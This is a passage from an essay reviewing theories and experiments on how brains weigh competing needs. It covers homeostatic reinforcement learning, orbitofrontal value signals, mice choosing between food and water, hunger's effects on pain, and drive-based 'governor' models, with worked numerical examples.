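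Too much water would be a punishment. Nine units at once would leave the animal with a surplus of 5 and raise its distance from 5 to about 5.83. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that the value of a dose rises with its size and then falls. Some earlier models multiplied the size of a dose by how deprived the animal was, so the value would keep rising.

They require that n > m > 1. Below the set points, this has four effects:

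- A larger dose is more rewarding than a smaller one.
- The same dose is more rewarding when the animal is more deprived of it.
- Other unmet needs make the dose less rewarding.
- Each additional unit adds less reward than the last, so the animal prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

The straight-line version falls just outside the condition because its exponents are equal, but it still shows all four effects when two needs are unmet. For example, greater hunger reduces the reward for water: if the food gap in the example were 6 instead of 3, a unit of water would earn only 0.50. But when water is the only need, the distance is just the water gap, and a unit earns 1 however thirsty the animal is. Setting n = 3 and m = 2 corrects this, so that the unit that takes the gap from 4 to 3 earns 2.80 and the unit that takes it from 1 to 0 earns 1.

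Keramati and Gutkin's reward is a training signal that adjusts the animal's values through the prediction error. The needs are combined before learning starts, so a reward of 0.76 doesn't show whether it came from water or food. The learner can still take thirst and hunger into account, because the body's state is part of the situation in which it learns. A designer could instead give each need its own learner.

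The theory has a neat mathematical result. Write γ for the discount factor, the fraction at which the agent counts a reward one step later, and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the distance at each step. When γ is less than 1, the discounted sum of rewards works out as

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting distance, D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the discounted sum of its future distances as small as possible. This is also how it stays healthy.

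Without discounting, a direct route and a dangerous one can earn the same total reward. An animal that goes from a distance of 5 straight to 0 earns 5. One that first lets the distance rise to 9 and then returns to 0 earns −4 + 9, which is also 5, although it may have come close to dying. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second route earns only −4 + 8.1 = 4.1, so the animal has a reason to avoid it.

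Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. A reviewer of their paper objected that the argument solves a problem that arises only in their formalism. An animal whose temperature reaches 45°C can't come back and collect the reward for cooling down, and the reviewer found the uncertainty of the future a more plausible reason to discount it. Another comment was that the equivalence follows from how the theory defines reward, so it can't show that real reward works this way. That seems right. The proof shows that the definition is coherent and useful, but experiments would have to show whether brains use it.

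A 1969 experiment by David McFarland is a problem for any theory that equates reward with a reduced need. Thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although it would have met their need just as well. Keramati and Gutkin respond that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a drink will reduce the need, and computes the reward from that estimate. On this account, water that an animal can't taste produces no reward, even though it reduces thirst. The same idea explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't.

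### Set points for health and company

Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only needs that the body regulates. They call extending it to social rewards a key challenge, so it doesn't yet apply to an evening where company matters. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* proposes that people also learn set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer acquires a distant set point, and studying for an exam is rewarding because it brings her closer to it. The paper cites evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on days with plenty of customers.

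With set points for health and company, the theory can compare the evening's options. Suppose the person starts 5 units short of each set point for rest, health and company, and the scores in the table are changes to these gaps. The starting distance is √75, about 8.66. The gym leaves gaps of 8, 1 and 2, a distance of 8.31. Television leaves 0, 7 and 5, a distance of 8.60, and the café leaves 4, 8 and 1, a distance of 9. The gym earns the largest reward, 0.35, because it reduces the distance the most.

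Suppose the person is tired and starts 8 units short of rest. The table is the same as before, so the sum would still favor the gym. But going to the gym now increases the distance from 10.68 to 11.22, because it widens the largest gap. Television reduces the distance to 9.11, so the person stays in. Using distance is more lifelike than using the plain sum, and it still relies on one number for each option.

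Adding the needs together and letting the loudest drive decide are two settings of Juechems and Summerfield's formula, and the exponents n and m determine which rule applies. In the simple version, n and m are equal, and the shared exponent is called k. Suppose the thirsty and hungry animal again has a water gap of 4 and a food gap of 3. When k is 1, the distance is the sum of the gaps, so a unit of water and a unit of food both earn 1 and the animal has no reason to prefer either. When k is 2, water earns more. As k grows, the distance approaches the largest gap alone. Water then earns almost 1 and food almost nothing, which is the loudest-drive rule applied to needs. When k is below 1, the animal prefers to finish off one need before turning to the other. At k = 0.5, food earns 2.27 and water 1.93, even though the animal is shorter of water.

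Juechems and Summerfield present their view as an alternative to the common currency. They argue that the brain tracks each need separately and acts on whichever is greatest. But their formula combines the separate gaps into one distance, and they describe value as a summary of whether the agent is getting closer to its goals. Their view therefore still produces a single number, and the disagreement is about what the brain tracks before it decides.

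They also describe an experiment, led by Juechems, in which people managed a virtual zoo. On each turn, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants. The zoo earned money according to whichever animal it had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned the same as two of each. Participants tended to correct the imbalance, and they gave about equal weight to how unbalanced the zoo was and how many animals were on offer. This shows that people can consider how much they already have of several things, as well as the size of an offer, when they choose. It is weaker evidence that they do so naturally, because they earned more money by keeping the numbers balanced. Juechems and Summerfield note that both animals were ultimately converted into money.

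### Who chooses the exponents?

In January 2018, Morville, Friston and colleagues complained in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* that existing theories of this kind rest on implausible assumptions, including circular definitions and "unprincipled drive functions". A reviewer of the 2014 paper had already objected that n and m were arbitrary. The reviewer wrote as the originator of the free energy principle, a rival theory in which organisms act to avoid states that are surprising for them. In this reviewer's view, a theory no longer counts as an account of what an animal ought to do if its proponents can add parameters as they like.

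The choice of exponents can change what the animal does, even within Keramati and Gutkin's condition that n > m > 1. Suppose the animal has a water gap of 4 and a food gap of 3, and can take either one unit of water, which leaves gaps of 3 and 3, or two units of food, which leaves 4 and 1. If n = 2 and m = 1.5, it compares 3² + 3² = 18 with 4² + 1² = 17 and takes the food. If n = 3 and m = 2, it compares 3³ + 3³ = 54 with 4³ + 1³ = 65 and takes the water. A theorist can therefore choose exponents to fit whichever choice the animal makes.

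An animal that minimises its distance from a set point should stop eating when it gets there, so to explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very palatable food that doesn't depend on need. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things from liking alone, such as taking another bite of dessert when full, and they admit that they don't know how people set their goals. The theory explains very little if a theorist can choose whatever set point fits what a person did.

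Units are a problem here too, because the distance formula puts a gap in water and a gap in food into the same sum. If we measured water in units twice as large, the gap of 4 would become 2, and food would seem the more urgent need although nothing in the animal had changed.

A defender could reply that evolution determines the function. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the exponents and the set points as products of evolution, which would make them facts to discover. Two of the 2018 critics later reviewed the field with Gutkin in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019). In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) require only that a drive function have its minimum at the set point and rise in every direction away from it. They credit Hulme and colleagues with arguing that such functions are compatible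 with curves showing how likely an animal is to survive in a given state.

This answer is partial, because many functions have the same general shape, but it suggests how to find the right one. If a biologist could measure how an animal's chance of survival falls as it runs short of water and as it runs short of food, the two curves would show how to weigh one need against the other, whatever units were used. It is much harder to think of a similar measurement for weighing a quiet evening at home against coffee with a friend.

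## What experiments show about competing needs and a common scale

An experimenter can measure how an animal trades one good against another by changing the amount of one until the animal gives up the other. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, describe doing this with rats, using sugar solution and bursts of electric current to the brain. If a rat trades these smoothly against each other, some part of its brain probably measures both on one scale.

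### Sugar against electric current

The electrode ended in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Stimulation there can be so rewarding that a rat will press a lever for it even when this means missing the day's only chance to eat. In the experiment, the rat touched one empty spout to get sugar and another to get a burst of current. One tube carried the sugar into its mouth and another drained its stomach, so it could keep swallowing without getting full. The sugar stayed the same throughout, but the number of pulses in the burst changed from one two-minute trial to the next.

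The rat took sugar almost every time when the burst had few pulses, but took the burst when it had many. At 34 and 38 pulses, it passed up bursts that it would work for when there was no sugar. A rat that took any burst above some threshold wouldn't have done this, and a rat that always put one reward ahead of the other wouldn't have changed its preference as the pulses increased.

Shizgal and Conover then tested whether the two rewards add up. One rat liked the sugar about as much as a burst of 43 pulses, so they put both on one spout and offered pulses alone on the other. The rat had given up sugar alone for 48 pulses, but it gave up the combination only when offered 68. If it had valued the combination only by the better of the two rewards, as in the loudest-drive rule, about 48 pulses should still have been enough.

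This doesn't show that the values add exactly. If the reward from current grew in proportion to the number of pulses, two rewards worth 43 pulses each should have matched a burst of 86. Either the reward grows faster than the number of pulses, or the rat valued the two rewards together at less than their sum. These figures also come from a single rat.

Two more experiments changed the rats' physical state. In one, a diuretic made rats short of salt. They then gave up some current for salt water, which they hadn't done when they had enough salt, but they worked just as hard as before for current alone. In the other, Shizgal and Conover closed the stomach drain. The rats swallowed about 30 ml of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat, and lost their preference for sugar plus current over the same current alone. Two rats came to prefer the current without the sugar. Their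 full stomachs had made the sugar unpleasant but hardly changed what they would do for current.

From this, Shizgal and Conover infer that the brain works out value in two stages. The earlier stage has to keep sweet and salty separate, because otherwise a shortage of salt would make sugar more attractive too. The later stage combines everything into one quantity, and the electrode acts there, after hunger and the need for salt have had their effect. This would explain how current from a crude wire can be rewarding to a rat. If only the total activity of the neurons matters, the current doesn't have to imitate a pattern. Other experiments support this, since stimulating many of these neurons slowly is as rewarding as stimulating a few fast. Shizgal and Conover add that experiments still need to test whether a lack of salt raises the value of salt and not of sugar.

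The experiments are good evidence for a common scale, but they don't settle whether it is used for learning or for choosing. The number of pulses changed between trials, so a rat presumably had to try the current to find out how strong it was. The scale may have measured rewards as they arrived and made the rat more inclined towards one spout or the other, which would make it a training signal. A choice signal would have to compare the two spouts before the rat touched either. The rats also never had to choose between two natural rewards, such as salt water and sugar.

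### Value signals in the cortex

Most of the evidence about the moment of choice comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain's surface just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of single neurons there in monkeys choosing between two juices. The amounts varied, so the choices revealed an exchange rate. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice about as often as two drops of peppermint tea, one drop of grape juice is worth two drops of tea to that monkey. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one juice on offer, some with which juice the monkey chose, and some with the value of the chosen juice. Kuwabara and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, describe these groups as the likely building blocks of a decision circuit, because they represent both the inputs to a choice and its outcome.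 Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that numerous studies of monkeys and people had confirmed that the area encodes subjective value.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), by the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, reviews brain scan studies, which cover a wider range of goods. Activity in the ventral striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, rises with the value of what a person is shown. This holds for food, money, attractive faces, social gains and moral outcomes. The activity also predicts the rates at which people trade some of these goods for others. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such evidence in 2012 and were among those who concluded that these regions contain a common currency.

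Recordings from electrodes inside the human brain show similar results. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients put values on snacks in an auction. Activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the value the patient gave.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv think neuroscientists have read too much into such correlations. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), they point out that a valuable option also attracts attention, speeds up movement and changes what the animal is about to do. Neural activity that correlates with any of these will also correlate with value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that merely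 identify the options could produce this mixture by chance.

They also object that many of the signals depend on what else is on offer. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That response looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, likewise found many neurons that followed the difference in value between two options once the monkey had seen both. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that neurons responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice was on offer.

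Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. A neuron that encodes value should respond the same way to one offer of 0.2 ml of juice as to two offers of 0.1 ml, presented in a combination the animal has never encountered. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came fairly close in 2019, when they offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found some orbitofrontal neurons whose activity tracked the value of the whole bundle.

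Stimulation experiments can test whether brain activity affects choices, not just whether the two are correlated. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2020) first offered monkeys two juices, one after the other. A strong current applied to the orbitofrontal cortex during the first offer made the monkeys more likely to choose the second juice, while current during the second offer made them more likely to choose the first, as if it had disrupted the valuation of the juice on offer. Current during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two juices, also made their choices more erratic.

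A weak current should add value instead of disrupting it, but this is hard to test because the neurons for the two juices are mixed together, and a current excites both kinds. To get around this, the experimenters used the known tendency of these neurons to spread their firing over whatever range of values is available. Suppose that the grape juice on offer is worth anything from 0 to 10 units and the tea anything from 0 to 5, and that each kind of neuron adds 10 spikes a second across its range. One extra spike a second then represents a whole unit of grape juice but only half a unit of tea. A current that adds one spike a second to both kinds of neuron should therefore make the monkey more likely to choose grape juice.

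The choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range. Across sessions, the size of the shift correlated with the difference in range at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. The smaller correlation leaves a lot unexplained, but it is hard to see why the current's effect would depend on the range of the offers if the current only attracted attention or prepared a movement.

Because these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, a given firing rate represents different values on different days, which fits poorly with the idea of one fixed scale. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that monkeys keep the same preferences when the range changes, so some later step must correct for the adaptation. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*,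 reported that a weak current can disturb the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

Results in rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats went on choosing between goods as before. Switching off the lateral part had made no difference either. The method was working, since it disrupted the same rats' performance in a task that demanded more and more effort for each reward. Kuwabara and colleagues, however, found that switching off the lateral part impaired mice's choices between juices. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, offer one possible explanation for the rat results, that the values in this area are part of a training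 signal. Another possibility is that several areas contribute to choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and notes that interfering with any of these areas changes decisions.

The case for a choice signal is fairly strong for monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa goes much further in WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, where he says that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preference, probably including whom to marry. The stimulation experiments show that the brain can compare one drink with another. But two juices serve much the same need, so the experiments don't test how the brain compares a drink with safety or company. The scans cover different kinds of goods, but they can't show that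 the activity determines the choice.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also doubt that most choices need a value signal anywhere in the brain. They define value as a single number for what one item is worth, which applies to goods of every kind and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers but deny that it usually does. Slime Mold Time Mold, whose theory has governors that vote on actions, cite their paper.

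Many choices are too easy to require weighing motives on a common scale. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. For harder choices, people can use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat can compare prices first and use other features only to break ties, or choose the flat that is better on most features. In experiments where people have to uncover the information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before looking at another, rather than going through the options one at a time, as one would to work out a total for each.

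These rules can lead to odd choices, but Hayden and Niv don't think this counts against the rules, because people's actual choices are full of anomalies.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject a universal scale for similar reasons. In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a citation measure) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown hold that research and teaching have no common measure, so nobody can say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. If the committee considers only these two people, it has to pick one of the values and decide by that. When several values matter, they expect people to rely on rankings, and they accept that by Arrow's theorem this leads to inconsistent choices. They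 count this in favour of their view, since experiments find such inconsistencies.

But if the first candidate's h-index were 41, a committee that had been deciding by research would still have to appoint the worse teacher for a single extra point, which few committees would do. Walasek and Brown could reply that this committee would decide by teaching instead. Something about the sizes of the gaps in research and teaching would then have made it switch, and a process that is sensitive to both sizes already does part of what a common scale does.

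Reinforcement learning offers another way to do without values. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation as a whole. The actor holds a tendency for each action and strengthens it when the outcome is better than the critic's estimate. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always take the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies would not show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

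Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) as evidence that people learn something like "take this one" rather than the value of each option. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair. Hayden and Niv argue that people who had learned values couldn't make this mistake, but people who had learned which option to take from each pair easily could.

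A learner that uses scores could make the same mistake, though, if it scores each option relative to the average of its own pair. Suppose the winning options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the losing ones −0.25 and −0.75. The pair averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the better option in each pair scores +0.25 and the worse one −0.25. The better losing option therefore scores higher than the worse winning one. So the experiment is evidence against value in Hayden and Niv's sense, which doesn't depend on the alternatives, but not against comparing options by a number.

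Sripada's reply to Hayden and Niv distinguishes between a common currency that might operate when the actor chooses and one that might operate when it learns. Even if the actor chooses without values, it learned its tendencies from the total reward that followed its actions, and that total adds up goods of different kinds. Hayden and Niv concede something similar, that reinforcement learning does presuppose a common scale for reward, although they say the scale needn't be consistent in the way economists require.

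This keeps the training signal but gives up the choice signal for any behaviour that people learn this way. Sripada acknowledges that an agent that used a common currency to learn doesn't necessarily need it to decide. He argues that a policy still carries information about value, since an optimal policy indicates which actions would bring the most reward. But his definition requires a currency to represent how good the options are, or how much better one is than another, and a policy with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 doesn't do that.

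Sripada has a better argument, which is that it is hard to see how a brain could manage without a common scale. People trade off many goods, and the trade-offs change whenever a food stops being nourishing or a gym closes. If the third action is taken away, the actor that learned 0, 0, 1 and 0 has no reason to prefer the fourth action, worth 3 drops, to the first, worth 1, whereas an agent that knew the values would move straight to the fourth. People whose favourite dish has run out don't usually order at random. Sripada also allows for a higher-level currency, used to choose between strategies instead of options, such as whether to use a shortcut or think the matter through.

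He presents all this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false in some areas of life, and Hayden and Niv allow that the brain sometimes computes values, so his view and theirs are closer than their titles suggest. Routine choices probably don't need a choice signal. A person who goes to the gym every Tuesday may go out of habit. The signal matters more when the options are new or their worth has just changed, and in those cases Hayden and Niv's shortcuts are the main alternative to it.

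### Hungry and thirsty at once

The experiments so far either tested one need at a time or offered goods that people and monkeys could take at leisure. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, made mice both hungry and thirsty and let them choose between food and water. They named the task after Buridan's ass, the equally hungry and thirsty donkey that stands halfway between food and water in an old philosophical puzzle.

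Each mouse's head stayed still between two spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. One odour meant both were available, and the mouse got a small drop from whichever spout it licked first. On a third of the trials, another odour meant neither was available. The food was so salty that mice wouldn't take it unless they were hungry. Fifteen mice completed 22 sessions of hundreds of trials each, continuing until they had had enough food and water.

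In experiments by Richman and colleagues, mice ate for a while, switched suddenly to drinking, and later switched back. The lengths of the runs fitted a constant chance of switching of about 6% at each choice, which makes an average run about 16 choices long. This behavior matched none of the three strategies the researchers considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, serving the greater need until the two were level and then alternating regularly, or choosing at random each time.

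The mice's needs still affected their choices. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at any moment by how much more water it would drink before it stopped, and measured hunger the same way. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the needs were roughly balanced, it repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and even when the other need was greater, the figure mostly stayed above 80%.

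Long probes recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. In the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse couldn't know whether anything would be on offer, the activity of about 20% of the neurons already predicted what it would choose. The prediction worked equally well after trials without a reward, so the activity wasn't just a trace of the last reward. The prediction got worse just before the mouse switched its choice, as though the brain were between two states. In *Neural study explores how mice decide whether to eat or drink* (Dohrn, 2023), Richman says that the mouse's brain is "constantly broadcasting its current goal".

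These mice carried on with what they were already doing, so they had in effect decided before each choice came up. This does not look like weighing. A mouse that weighed its needs afresh each time would drink when its thirst was greater than its hunger, eat when its hunger was greater, and switch back and forth when the two were nearly equal.

Richman and colleagues fitted a model to the data in which the mouse's goal is a point on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger sets the depth of one hollow and thirst the depth of the other, and both become shallower as the mouse eats and drinks. Random jolts usually move the point only within its hollow, but sometimes a run of jolts carries it over the ridge into the other. What the mouse does when the odour arrives depends on which hollow the point is in.

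With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced the runs and the influence of need. It also correctly predicted that mice would be more likely to switch after longer waits between choices, even if their needs stayed the same. Richman and colleagues also used light to switch on thirst neurons in hungry mice for ten seconds at a time. Some bursts made the mice change to water and others didn't, as the model predicts if extra thirst only deepens the hollow for water. The researchers found no region that controlled the switches, but they recorded from only a small fraction of the brain.

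Someone who believes in a single choice signal has two replies. One is that the landscape contains a common scale. In a system of this kind, if the hollows have the same shape, the time the point spends in each depends on the difference in their depths:

time on water / time on food = exp(difference in depth / strength of the jolts).

If the hollows are equally deep, the mouse spends half its time in each. If the water hollow is deeper by an amount equal to the strength of the jolts, the mouse spends about 2.7 times as long drinking as eating. Hunger and thirst can be subtracted from each other like this only if both are in the same units. The mouse in the model therefore trades one need against the other, but over many minutes rather than at each lick.

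The other reply is that a score could produce the runs if it included a bonus for carrying on. Let d be the advantage of the current activity over its rival and b the bonus, and suppose that

chance of repeating = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))).

With a bonus of 2.7, the mouse would repeat its last choice 94% of the time when its needs are balanced and 85% of the time when the other need is ahead by 1. Both figures fit what the mice did. A bonus that faded with time would also explain why they switched more after a wait. The purpose of the bonus is less clear. It doesn't seem to be to save the effort of changing places, because mice that could move around a chamber also ate and drank in runs, even though they had to cross the chamber after every reward, whether they chose food or water next.

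Every rewarded trial offered the same two drops, so the odour gave the mouse nothing new to evaluate, and the activity before it could equally reflect a decision already made. Suddenly tripling the amount of water would be a more revealing test. If a mouse in the middle of a run of eating turned to the water at once, it would have to be comparing the offers. If it kept eating until its goal happened to drift, its current goal would be determining its choice.

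These results count against a signal that weighs all motives again before each act, but they are compatible with one that influences which goal the animal has and when that goal changes. In the choice between the couch and the gym, for example, a person watching television may stay on the couch mainly because they are already there.

### Hunger against pain and fear

Hunger and thirst both build slowly. Nicholas Betley, a biologist who studies hunger, said in The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* that the landscape model leaves out immediate threats and pain. His own work suggests that the brain handles these differently from hunger and thirst.

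Much of that work concerns a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal needs food. Switching them on makes even well-fed mice eat, and sometimes makes them put food before company, safety or water. In 2018, Betley's team showed that hungry mice spent less time than others licking a paw that a chemical had inflamed. Hunger didn't change their reaction to the brief pain of heat or pressure. Brief pain suppressed appetite, but lasting pain didn't. Betley's explanation is that an animal whose injury takes months to heal still has to leave its nest. About 300 hunger neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain, could almost completely stop the lasting pain by themselves.

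Hungry mice licked their paws less even with no food in front of them, so hunger seems to have reduced the pain itself rather than only raising the value of food. In the table of motives for the evening, one drive changed another drive's scores before they were added up. Suppose that leaving the nest scores +3 for food and −4 for pain, so the mouse stays in. If hunger halves the pain score to −2, the total becomes +1 and the mouse goes out. Someone who saw only the mouse leaving couldn't tell whether it had weighed hunger against pain or had stopped feeling much pain.

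Hunger signals didn't seem to suppress fear directly, and Betley's team couldn't find a particular place where the two interact. In unpublished work that Betley presented in June 2024, mice that could smell a predator went for food only when the experimenters switched on enough of their hunger neurons, and the number needed differed between mice. That number could be the point at which hunger outweighs fear on a common scale, but it could equally be a threshold that hunger has to pass to open a gate. Varying the strength of the smell could distinguish the two explanations. On a common scale, the number of hunger neurons needed should rise in a regular way as the smell gets stronger, while a fixed gate would open at the same number each time.

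Henning Fenselau's group reported that month that active hunger neurons affect the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure that helps regulate emotion. They strengthen hunger signals there and weaken anxiety signals coming from the amygdala. The two kinds of signal compete there by changing each other's strength, but nobody has shown that their sum then determines what the mouse does.

So the brain settles some conflicts between needs, at least in part, before any overall comparison could occur. A final choice signal might still exist, but the motives that reach it would already have altered one another. Even for a mouse with a sore paw, it is too simple to treat each drive as contributing its own number independently, as the table does.

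### Bids in the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are the best-known candidate for a place where rival behaviours finally compete. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed in 1999 that these structures are the vertebrate brain's general solution to the problem of selection. One advantage of a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. If ten systems suppressed each other directly, each would need a connection to the other nine, for a total of 90. With a central selector, each needs one connection to it and one back, for a total of 20.

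The lamprey's basal ganglia select a behaviour by inhibiting all behaviours by default and releasing only the one with the strongest bid to the striatum. Guyenet, quoted by Slate Star Codex, says that the strength of a bid represents how valuable the behaviour appears to the animal at that moment.

If that is right, the bids already share a scale, because the striatum couldn't pick the stronger of two bids if they came in different units. Both bids arrive as the firing of neurons, and any two firing rates can be compared. Getting the rates right is harder. If the region that signals danger fired twice as fast for the same threat, the lamprey would flee when it didn't need to. Evolution or learning has to tune each region so that a bid's strength reflects how much is at stake, and that tuning sets how much each need counts relative to the others. The needs would then be converted into a common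 currency before the bids are sent, so the lamprey wouldn't need a separate step to do it.

A selector could avoid exchange rates between motives if it followed a fixed order and ignored their strength. Disorders of the basal ganglia suggest that strength does matter. Dopamine makes the striatum more sensitive to bids, and mice without any dopamine sit almost motionless. Guyenet describes a former miner, Jim, who would sit or stand still unless somebody prompted him, and who sometimes kept lifting his spoon for two minutes after his plate was empty. His condition, abulia, usually involves damage to the basal ganglia or related circuits and often responds to drugs that increase dopamine signalling. A selector that went only by rank would always let the top bid through, however weak. But a bid seems to have to be strong enough, as well as stronger than its rivals. This isn't conclusive, since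 each behaviour could have its own threshold, with dopamine lowering all of them together.

In Guyenet's account, the strength of a bid is a choice signal. Whether it takes all motives into account depends on what goes into each bid. If the region for fleeing responds only to danger and the region for feeding only to hunger, picking the strongest bid follows the loudest-drive rule. If each region takes account of every need its behaviour would affect, picking the strongest bid means picking the behaviour with the highest total. Guyenet's description fits either version. One could test this by starving a lamprey and exposing it to a predator with no food nearby. If hunger weakened its bid to flee, that bid would be responding to more than danger.

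## Separate drives that each keep their own account

A brain could keep a separate record for each drive of how actions affect it, and then make each choice by a vote among the drives. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025) describes such a mind. It consists of governors, which are feedback loops that each keep one variable near a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The distance between the variable and its target is the governor's error. There are governors for thirst, pain, fear and so on, but no part of the mind keeps a general record of how good things are.

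A vote is a number that a governor attaches to an action. Slime Mold Time Mold say they are speculating about the details. The number of votes might depend on the size of the governor's current error, so that a very thirsty person's thirst governor has many. Or it might depend on the governor's prediction of how much the action will change its error, which would explain why someone in no pain still avoids an electric fence. A governor can vote for many actions at once, and some actions get votes from several governors. Eating a hamburger, for example, gets votes from the governors for salt, fat and calories. The action with the most votes happens next, provided it wins by a large enough margin.

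### The mouse with two levers

Slime Mold Time Mold argue for this design with the example of a mouse in a cage whose temperature varies wildly. A red lever warms the cage a little and a blue lever cools it. They claim a mouse that learned by reward and punishment would end up helpless.

Suppose the cage gets too hot. The mouse tries the red lever, which makes things worse, so it gives that lever a value of −1. It then tries the blue lever, feels better and gives that lever a value of +1. Since blue has always been rewarding, the mouse keeps pressing it after the cage has become comfortable, and soon the cage is too cold. Further presses are now punishing, so the value of blue falls to 0 and the mouse stops pressing it. But red, which would warm the cage, still has a value of −1, so the mouse doesn't press it either and stays cold.

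A mouse with governors would have one that keeps it from getting too hot and another that keeps it from getting too cold. Both learn that blue lowers the mouse's temperature and red raises it. The hot governor votes for blue when the mouse is too hot, and the cold governor votes for red when it is too cold.

The reward learner in this story is unusually bad at learning. Standard methods, including the Q-learning that Slime Mold Time Mold use to explain reinforcement learning, store a value for each action in each situation. With two situations and two levers, the mouse needs only four values: +1 for blue and −1 for red when it is hot, and the reverse when it is cold.

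Slime Mold Time Mold anticipate this reply. They say the mouse would need thousands of values, because the weather might also be sunny or overcast, the mouse might be bored, or the lab technicians might be talking too loudly. They add that learning that blue is bad in a cold cage would teach the mouse nothing about blue in a hot one.

The number of situations is not a serious problem, since a learner can discover that the technicians' chatter makes no difference. The point about generalising is stronger. A mouse that knows that blue cools the cage can work out what to do at a new temperature, which a mouse with only stored scores can't do. But a mouse doesn't need two governors to know what the levers do. Suppose a single learner knows that blue lowers the temperature by one degree, and scores each outcome by how much closer it brings the mouse to 22°C, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.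 At 26°C, blue reduces the distance from 4 to 3 and scores +1. At 18°C, it increases the distance from 4 to 5 and scores −1. This mouse can choose the right lever at either temperature by comparing the levers on one number.

It is also unclear what a governor is supposed to store. Slime Mold Time Mold say that governors learn how actions change the world, for example that blue lowers the temperature, which it does whatever the mouse needs. They also say that something like Q-learning runs inside each governor and tracks how each action changes that governor's error in each situation. Blue reduces the hot governor's error at 26°C but not at 18°C, so this second kind of record depends on the situation, just as the reward learner's does.

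In another part of the series, a fear governor predicts −1,000 points from a terrible situation. The person freezes and cowers, and the result is only −100. In reinforcement learning, this is a prediction error of +900. The points are values under another name, but each value belongs to one governor. Slime Mold Time Mold reject a general value, which would make 2 points from hot chocolate the same as 2 points from high fives.

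Slime Mold Time Mold partly acknowledge a problem with keeping the records separate. Someone who warms up at a campfire on a freezing day reduces the cold governor's error. The hot governor has no error at the time, and they don't know whether it learns much from this. If it learned nothing, the person would have to relearn in summer that fires are hot. People don't have to do this, so either governors learn while their errors are zero or they share some knowledge.

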